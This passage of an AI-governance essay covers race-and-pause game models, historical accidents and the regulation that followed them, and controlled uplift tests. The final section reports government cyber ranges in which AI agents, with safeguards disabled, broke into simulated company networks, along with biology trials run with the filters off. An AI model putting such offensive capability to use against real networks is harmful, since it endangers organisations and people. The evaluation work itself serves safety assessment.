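
- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if the other does and race if the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust.
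- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because rushing then gives less of an advantage. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

Tan assumes that holding back doesn't change the chance of disaster, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the winner's own precautions determine the risk, so a state that pauses and still wins has prevented a catastrophe, and a pause by both removes the danger entirely. Pausing and racing therefore carry different risks, so the shared cost of a catastrophe no longer cancels out when a state compares them.

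This second assumption favours a moratorium. A paused state can still win, so a moratorium in the model leads to safe superintelligence rather than none. If a mutual pause kept both states from ever getting the prize, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7. Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see the danger as greater, but their evidence is mostly polls, experts' statements and the largely non-binding measures that followed ChatGPT's release. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

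*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a conclusion between the two positions. It models two profit-maximising companies that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both companies' profits, and the risk grows as the company gets further ahead. The leader can therefore protect its own profits by slowing down.

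Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with a strategy they call pacing, in which the leader may wait for safety and for its rival to catch up. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. In one of their examples with intermediate risk, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. That small loss is enough to keep both companies racing if each expects the other to.

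An incident that raised the companies' estimate of the risk could move them out of the range where only racing is stable. But it might come too late, because even under the pacing strategy, a leader that is already far ahead of safety keeps racing, since it would lose too much by waiting. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a lead before its rival notices, so at intermediate risk, pacing lasts only when the delay before release is short. An incident that led to outside inspection of unreleased models could therefore help, even if it didn't change anyone's opinion of the danger.

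What a competitor can expect from its rivals also depends on its own actions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the worked example, a government that announces a crash programme after an incident raises its rival's q, while a government that visibly slows down may lower it.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust, in which the main difficulty is verifying that states comply with an agreement. Inspections thorough enough to do this may expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this risk will probably prevent arms control for AI in general, but that states would accept it for a treaty on superintelligence because the gains are so large.

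### Incidents as a reason to keep an agreement

If the rivals do agree to limits, they will have to decide when to relax them, and new incidents could influence that decision. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power used to train a model. People would still use AI systems at least as powerful as today's, so harm from those systems would continue to provide evidence for deciding when to relax the cap.

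Finke treats harmful incidents as a sign that the limits should stay, but a quiet period as only weak evidence for relaxing them. Five years without trouble from weaker systems would be little evidence of what stronger ones would do. Quiet periods may also be rare. One register recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

Finke also warns that anyone who wanted the limits to continue could deliberately cause incidents. Cappelen and colleagues considered a staged near-accident as a way to win a ban, and a rule tied to incidents would give people a reason to stage them for as long as the agreement lasted. AI companies, by contrast, would have an incentive to hide incidents or blame them on users. Finke rates a condition based on incidents as highly verifiable, which seems optimistic, since Finke also notes that it may be unclear whether to attribute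 a harm to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limits. The signatories could extend it by two years if they couldn't agree on the conditions. A state could withdraw after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up, which would bring back the belief that somebody else will build more capable AI anyway.

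### Voters and divided companies

All of these models treat a country or a company as a single player with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out elections, and that a party trying to keep the American presidency may make short-term decisions that harm the country in the long run.

Elections could also help a shared danger slow the race. A disaster that harms two countries equally cancels out in Tan's comparison, but voters may remove the politicians who approved the project and spare those who only failed to stop a foreign one. For the politicians who approved it, losing office would work like the penalty K. The legislator in the hospital example can win votes for her licensing bill without working out what a rival government will do. But voters can also punish a government for falling behind, and a president who expects that will see the race much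 as Tan does.

Companies are divided as well. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, cited by Fudenberg and Koh, that urged the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing AI development. If an incident led enough of those employees at one company to refuse to work on the next model, that company would be at a disadvantage and its rivals might move ahead, unless the rivals' employees refused too.

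## What accidents did to other technologies

Klee's forecast of a decades-long setback for AI rests on the Three Mile Island accident, after which the United States approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. People who cite the accident tend to be too sure that it caused that gap. Other accidents killed far more people but changed much less, while one that injured a single person helped put a company out of business.

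### Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 began with a cooling fault, and operators' mistakes made it worse. The small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anybody's health, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The roughly two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, which the NRC compares with about 6 for a chest X-ray.

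About 140,000 people left the area anyway. Officials had given conflicting accounts, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. According to an essay on warning shots in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, the NRC then tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, the industry founded a body to inspect plants and compare their performance, and utilities cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984.

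Many of those cancellations came before the accident, so it could not have caused them. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, traced American reactors from construction permit to completion or cancellation. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979. Utilities ordered their last reactor in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973.

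Utilities had stopped needing new plants. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year in the 1960s, but by only about 3% after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Utilities aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, and from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more. Interest rates peaked near 20% around the time of the accident, which made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for years. Builders had also started work on some reactors with only a tenth of the design finished. GAO, Congress's auditor, also put the accident last in the sequence and found that it hardened opposition that already existed.

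The accident may still have contributed to the other 60%. New safety rules probably did raise the cost of reactors that were half built in 1979, and Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident damaged the credibility of an industry that had promised it couldn't happen. They think it mattered much less for new orders, which had already stopped. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without a comparable accident.

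Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view, arguing that the accident itself halted the growth of the American fleet and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. But they start from an old goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, and utilities had already ordered too few to reach it. The accident may have mattered more later, by making investors and voters unwilling to try again once interest rates had fallen. An industry with many reactors on order might have survived it with little more than new training rules.

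### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 killed about 30 people within three months. The World Health Organization estimates about 9,000 later cancer deaths, a figure other researchers dispute. The authorities moved about 116,000 people out at first and another 210,000 after 1990. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed the radiation two days after the explosion.

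Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted two conventions in Vienna. One obliges a country to warn others of an accident whose radiation could reach them, and the other sets up a system for requesting and giving help. The warning convention came into force a month later, and OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to it.

The Option Space credits this speed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and counted the Soviet Union as a member. The UN's Law of the Sea convention was a much larger job and took nine years to negotiate. But the two nuclear conventions also required very little of countries, which did not have to build fewer or safer reactors.

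The pressure to stop building came from voters. In Finland, the share of people with a favourable view of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22%. A 1987 referendum in Italy led to the closure of the country's existing plants and a ban on new ones. Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that in many places approval has never recovered. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) compared Swedish municipalities that received different amounts of radioactive rain after Chernobyl. After adjusting for each municipality's earlier views on nuclear power, it found that places with more caesium in the ground were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Because the weather determined which places were exposed, this is unusually good evidence that exposure to a harm changes votes.

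### How much did Chernobyl slow reactor building?

In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to measure Chernobyl's effect on reactor construction in the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant. They compared the average yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident, giving each country its own baseline. The table shows the estimated change in reactors added per country per year.

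| Countries | Country baselines only | Also adjusted for income per person | Also adjusted for each country's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

All of these except the +0.01 differ from zero by more than chance would easily explain. The slowdown was 0.7 to 0.9 reactors a year larger in the democracies. Democracies also had more growth to lose, since they had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985.

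The design has a serious weakness. Every country heard about Chernobyl, so there is no unaffected group to compare with, and the estimates include the effects of anything else that changed from 1986 on, such as that year's collapse in oil prices. The measure also lags, because it counts a reactor only when it starts operating, years after it was ordered. Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998) gives the extreme example of Watts Bar 1, a Tennessee reactor ordered in 1970 and licensed to operate in 1996.

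American utilities placed their last reactor order before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. They kept finishing old orders through the 1980s and then ran out of them. Makarin and colleagues see the growth after 1979 as a sign that Three Mile Island had done little harm, and they attribute the stagnation after 1986 to Chernobyl. Poberejsky and Gex attribute the same stagnation to Three Mile Island.

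Makarin and colleagues are more persuasive on how competing industries use an accident politically. They matched donations from fossil-fuel companies, which compete with nuclear power, to about 37,000 votes and absences by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. After the accident, they were less likely to vote for it and more likely to vote against it. Donors may have been rewarding members who were changing their minds anyway, so this doesn't prove that the money bought votes. But in Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions also became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident, and no more likely to speak about other safety problems.

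The slowdown also did harm. To meet demand, owners ran old reactors past their planned retirement dates, and older reactors have more accidents. The paper estimates that the extra air pollution took 318 million years of life worldwide, but it cautions against taking that figure literally, and the figure doesn't subtract the years saved by avoiding meltdowns. A freeze on new models could have a similar side effect if it kept people using old, less secure AI systems for longer.

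### Germany after Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The accident has the same maximum international rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was still there to convene governments, but this time they agreed on a voluntary plan. The IAEA says the plan covers 12 areas of work, from safety assessments to emergency preparedness. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011), the plan did not require countries to admit outside monitors and gave the agency no enforcement power. Canada called it timid. One likely reason governments settled for a voluntary plan is that the contamination mostly stayed in Japan and the Pacific, and conventions on warning and assistance already existed.

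After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan closed all its reactors and later reopened some. Germany took eight of its seventeen reactors offline almost at once. By May the government had decided to close the rest by 2022, and the last ones shut in April 2023.

Germany had mostly decided to phase out nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) describe protests going back to the 1970s and a phase-out plan that Gerhard Schröder's government negotiated around 2000, which already set 2022 as the end date. Angela Merkel's government had pushed that date into the 2030s only months before Fukushima. After the accident, about 250,000 people marched against nuclear power, and she returned to the earlier plan. That plan might not have existed without the Greens' decades of work.

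Germany's reactor closures were large enough for their costs to be measured. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis et al., 2022) used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The estimated cost to society is €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier draft put the figure at about $12 billion, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method, but even the lower figure is hard to justify by the risk of another meltdown.

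Yet 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in 2015. People who die early from coal smoke don't know which power station was responsible, so nobody protests on their behalf. If a country limited AI development and so missed a medical discovery, the patients it would have helped would be just as hard to identify. Whether or not a strict limit is wise, this makes it easier to keep.

Some responses to accidents have not lasted. SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* reports that by 2026 American regulators were considering looser nuclear rules, including exempting some plants from requirements for containment structures and off-site emergency planning.

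### Drugs, genes and viruses

The most far-reaching law in any of these cases followed thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in West Germany and dozens of other countries gave to pregnant women from the late 1950s. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it.

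Senator Estes Kefauver had worked for several years on a drug bill, mainly about prices, that had stalled. Newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed a heavily altered version of the bill. Since then, companies have had to prove to the FDA that a new drug works before they can sell it. This requirement went well beyond the accident that got the law passed, because thalidomide's problem was that it was unsafe. The legislator in the hospital example hopes her two-year-old licensing bill will pass in much the same way.

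Kelsey could delay thalidomide's approval only because of an earlier disaster. In 1937 a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and a law passed the next year made companies show the FDA that new drugs were safe. Rules on medical research also built up gradually. AI Impacts lists three American scandals that became public between 1964 and 1972, in which doctors injected elderly patients with cancer cells, infected children with hepatitis and left Black men's syphilis untreated. The cancer study led to hearings and more hospital review committees. Congress did not pass the law that led to review boards for research on people at institutions receiving federal money until 1974, after the other two scandals.

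A single death can stop work at one institution. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. The FDA halted the university's gene-therapy trials in January 2000 after finding that the researchers had broken their own protocol. Congress did not ban gene therapy, but the field lost money and confidence, and the United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. It is hard to say how much of that delay Gelsinger's death caused, because the technique also often failed and a different therapy later gave several children leukaemia.

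In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. The editing caused no known injury, but it broke a taboo, and scientists condemned him almost unanimously. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Several prominent scientists proposed a worldwide moratorium on births from edited embryos, but governments never adopted a binding one, and laboratories in some countries still edit embryos for research. The profession could agree quickly because hardly anyone else wanted to make edited babies, nobody was making money from them, and no army needed them.

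American policy on gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more contagious or more deadly, has gone back and forth:

- In January 2012, influenza researchers paused some of their own work for a year, after two teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets.
- In October 2014, the White House paused federal funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. That summer a government laboratory had possibly exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax, and workers elsewhere had found forgotten vials of smallpox.
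- In December 2017, the government lifted the pause and set up a committee to review proposals, which then saw only a handful.
- In May 2024, the White House issued a broader policy, to take effect a year later.
- In May 2025, a day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and paused funding for dangerous experiments in the meantime. The White House missed its own deadline.

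Mishaps that killed nobody were enough to cause the 2014 pause, which restricted research itself. But the pause applied only to federal money, allowed exemptions and lasted three years. The government can most easily pause work it pays for, and it doesn't pay for most frontier AI work.

### Driverless cars

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her. Then, apparently because its software had misclassified the collision, it began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

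California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had not properly disclosed the footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

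Much of that competition came from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. Waymo ran the same kind of service on the same streets and kept its permits. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Regulators, and eventually passengers, blamed one company rather than the technology.

Concealment made several of these cases worse. The Soviet government kept quiet about Chernobyl, officials contradicted each other at Three Mile Island, and the researchers in Gelsinger's trial had failed to report earlier side effects properly. Regulators can forgive a technical failure more easily than an attempt to hide one. That gives AI developers a good reason to be candid, but it also means a candid developer may face no new limits after a serious incident.

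### Covid-19, Colonial Pipeline and mad cow disease

Covid-19 killed millions of people but led to weaker international rules than most experts on pandemics wanted. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments strengthened the existing rules on reporting disease. Ebola in 2014 led to calls for better cooperation but no new binding agreement. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, more than three years after they agreed to negotiate. The Option Space calls it the first binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness, but the agreement has no direct means of enforcement and the United States is not taking part.

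People disagreed about where the virus came from. AI Impacts concluded in December 2023 that suspicion of a Wuhan laboratory had led to no significant policy change. The 2025 funding order looks like a partial exception, but it came only after five years and a change of president. A government that doubts the official explanation of a disaster can ignore it indefinitely, and a later government can return to the issue when that is useful.

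Nearly everyone agreed on the cause of the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021. Criminals used a stolen password to get into the company's network and locked its business computers. The company shut down the pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the American East Coast, for about five days, and petrol stations ran out of fuel. Within three weeks the federal government issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines, which until then had only voluntary guidelines. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks, but left the details to an agency that was still working on them more than three years later.

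These sensible measures applied mainly to the owners of the equipment. Of these cases, Colonial most resembles the hospital attack described at the start. If investigators had found that an AI model wrote the malicious software, some people would have wanted limits on AI, but the stolen password would still have been the easiest thing to fix.

Harm from one technology can also turn people against another. Mad cow disease spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle, which had nothing to do with genetic modification. But AI Impacts lists the disease, along with the cloning of Dolly the sheep, among the events behind European hostility to genetically modified crops. Opposition rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, supermarkets removed the products, and the European Union stopped approving new ones for several years. Officials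 had been wrong about the safety of beef, so people had little reason to trust them about modified crops. The size of the effect is uncertain because the evidence is mostly that the events came close together, but the example suggests that AI could face opposition over harm it didn't cause.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in production. They later agreed to phase out production altogether. The Option Space says that countries have now eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

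Efforts to protect the ozone layer began before British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, so the discovery doesn't fully explain the strong treaty that followed. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and governments had signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985. (AI Impacts wrongly lists the Vienna treaty as a result of the discovery.) The UN Environment Programme had spent years preparing for an agreement, and its director, Mostafa Tolba, was an effective broker. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for a decade, but it had been working on substitutes and could expect to sell them once CFCs were gone. This removed the main opponent and made it easier for the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, to support a strong treaty.

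The treaty also allowed for disagreement by letting governments begin with modest cuts and strengthen them as the science improved. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund from 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the cuts. Someone designing limits on AI could copy all of this, but finding substitutes would be hard. A refrigerator works just as well with another gas, whereas the companies building frontier models are selling capability itself, for which nobody has a harmless substitute.

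### Comparing the cases

The table lists the cases by date, with the strongest response to each. "Speed" is the time from when the event became public to the first major official action.

| Case | Harm | Attribution | Speed | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Over 10,000 children with birth defects | Clear | 11 months in the US | Lasting limits on new drugs |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No detectable illness | Clear | Months | Safety rules; a disputed share in the end of new building |
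| Ozone hole, 1985 | Mostly future skin cancer | Probable, then clear | 2 years | Worldwide phase-out |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, and many later cancers | Clear | 5 months | Treaties on warning and help; a halt in Italy |
| Gelsinger, 1999 | One death | Clear | 4 months | Halt to one university's trials |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Mass evacuation, little detectable illness from radiation | Clear | Days in Germany | Halt in Germany; voluntary plan elsewhere |
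| US laboratory lapses, 2014 | No known illness | Clear | About 4 months | Three-year pause in research funding |
| He Jiankui, 2018 | No known injury | Clear | 13 months to his sentence | Ban on one use |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Millions of deaths | Disputed | 5 years | Treaty without enforcement |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel shortages | Clear, but to criminals and a password | 3 weeks | Rules for infrastructure owners |
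| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | Clear | 22 days | Halt for one company |

The response to an accident is easier to predict from who already had the power to act than from the number of deaths, which is almost no help. California could stop Cruise's driverless cars in three weeks because Cruise needed state permits, and the FDA could stop the University of Pennsylvania's gene therapy trials because they needed its permission. Officials without such a power had to wait for a legislature or a treaty. In most countries an AI developer needs no licence to train a model, so there would be no licence to withdraw after an accident.

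The Option Space looks at international agreements in particular, and concludes that they are likelier under five conditions:

- an established institution can convene governments and draft a text;
- the cause is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the interests of the main powers are aligned;
- a workable solution is ready.

This is a sensible list, but it comes from four main cases, and when there are more conditions than cases, almost any pattern will seem to fit. The Option Space itself presents the list as a rough guide. Scientists were still confirming the cause of the ozone hole while diplomats negotiated the Montreal Protocol. Covid-19 crossed every border, and an established institution already existed to deal with it. Of the agreements that followed the four main cases, only the Montreal Protocol limited what anyone could produce.

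All these comparisons suffer from selection bias, because people remember an accident partly for what it changed. Suppose that 100 frightening incidents happen and ten lead to strict rules. If historians remember all ten of those and only ten of the others, half of the remembered cases will have led to strict rules, even though only a tenth of all the incidents did. The Option Space chose well-documented cases that people in AI governance often mention, and such cases are likely to be misleading in this way.

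Some major accidents did not stop the technology involved, though these cases are often forgotten. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale in England caught fire and released far more radioactivity than the later accident at Three Mile Island. The British government suppressed parts of the official inquiry's report and kept building nuclear power stations. In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people. Other countries made chemical companies disclose more about what they stored, and the companies continued to make pesticides.

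### Where AI is different

A nuclear reactor is easy to stop. It costs billions, stays in one place and takes years to build, and its owner needs permission at every stage, so a regulator who opposes it can end the project by delaying approval. Training a frontier model is similar in some ways, because it requires an enormous data centre that is hard to hide. But once the model exists, anyone who has its files can copy them in hours, so a country that shuts a model down may still have to deal with copies, a problem it doesn't face when it closes a nuclear plant.

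AI also has more producers. Germany could give up nuclear power whether or not France did, because French reactors didn't make German coal plants obsolete. An AI company that stops may quickly lose its customers to a foreign model. When Cruise stopped operating, passengers could still use Waymo.

Military value may matter more than either. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering radioactive material both times. The air force stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in flight, but the United States went on making nuclear weapons. Governments that gave up civilian reactors after an accident had other ways to generate electricity. If governments come to see frontier AI as a weapon, the bomber crashes are probably a better precedent than the reactor accidents.

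Daily use of AI is less clearly an obstacle to limiting more capable AI. Nuclear plants supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity before 2011, so Germans used the technology every day, but they could switch to coal without noticing a difference. People who rely on an AI assistant would notice losing it, but a limit on more capable AI wouldn't take it away. Such a limit would be more like refusing to license new reactors than closing old ones, and governments have usually found refusing new licenses much easier.

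## Controlled tests of what current AI adds to dangerous projects

AI's role in an attack is easier to dispute than the reactor's role in the Chernobyl radiation, because people can always object that the criminals would have managed without AI. Whether the objection is right depends on uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people could do without it. The most reliable way to measure uplift is to give AI to a random half of a group and compare the two halves. Researchers have done this with beginners in a biology laboratory. Tests of computer intrusion mostly measure what AI can do alone, and the best experiments on persuasion compare AI with skilled people.

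### Biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, they spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, each working alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless laboratory virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how to do it.

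The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. AI looked more useful on narrower measures. In the task of growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step.

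Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks. It suggests that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of succeeding at a typical task by about 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or slightly lowered a beginner's chances, but it is unlikely to have tripled them.

A multiplier of 1.42 would make it hard to attribute any particular success to AI. If 100 people would succeed at a task without AI, 142 would succeed with it. Assuming that AI never led anyone to fail, there would be about a 30% chance (42 in 142) that a successful person who was caught had needed it. That chance exceeds 50% only when the multiplier is above two.

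The trial can't settle what AI adds in 2026. It was weak even as a test of 2025 models. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but with the success rates they actually got, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds about two times in three. GPT-5 became available with only about two weeks left, and models have improved a great deal since. The models in the trial often gave wrong answers on the hardest design task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but beginners may still fail because the work takes hands-on practice. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

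In other respects the trial was easier than a real weapons project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one working process. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

The British government sounded more alarmed in December 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AI was helping non-experts do laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. This needn't contradict the trial. Experts had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells unless somebody taught them in person, yet most of those with AI succeeded, as did more than half of those without it. A beginner's success with AI is therefore weak evidence that AI helped, unless we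 also know how many beginners would have succeeded with a search engine.

AI companies also set their own danger thresholds, which treat known and novel weapons differently. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help a beginner make a known biological or chemical threat, and the "Critical" level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models could meaningfully help beginners make known weapons. Anthropic's evidence included a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The laboratory trial gives a reason to discount that result, since people who can write a good plan may still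 be unable to carry it out.

The study is much less reassuring about novel weapons. Its participants were beginners using established techniques, whereas the people most likely to develop something new already have the hands-on skills those beginners lacked. Asking experts to invent a pathogen would be unethical, so companies have to judge this threshold from indirect tests, and outsiders can't easily check their judgement.

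### Breaking into computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and tells AI agents to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first scouting to full takeover. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model became the first to finish the range in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later version of the model. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range.

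| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
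| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones was an easy target. The models started with access to the network, nobody tried to stop them, and they were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Some of these objections do not apply to Zero Energy. It has stronger defences, including automatic protection on its computers, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

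The test on AISI's cyber range was still easier than a real attack on a well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. No security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. One standard set of Windows protections was off, the software lacked the latest security updates, and the network had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error let the models start further inside the network than the researchers intended, though without login credentials.

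Zero Energy gives no figure for how much the models would help a human attacker, because AISI didn't measure it. The figure would depend heavily on the attacker. With an unrestricted model, someone with no skills might go from having no chance against such a network to having a good one, while an expert team might only save time and money.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. But it said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. If criminals attacked thirty hospitals now and police said the attackers were unskilled people who had relied on AI, that claim would be much easier to believe than it would have been two years ago.

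But the NCSC advised organisations to fix their networks by installing security updates within hours, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups. Its deputy technology chief, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said that the tools to protect Britain from AI-powered attacks already exist.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

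AISI also estimates the longest cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring each task by how long it would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes on a deliberately tight computing budget. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over two years, the slower rate would turn 16 minutes into about two hours, and the faster rate would turn it into about nine hours.

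Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI can't say whether they mark the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump, partly because its test has become too easy. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen other cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, so the improvement probably wasn't limited to AISI's tasks.

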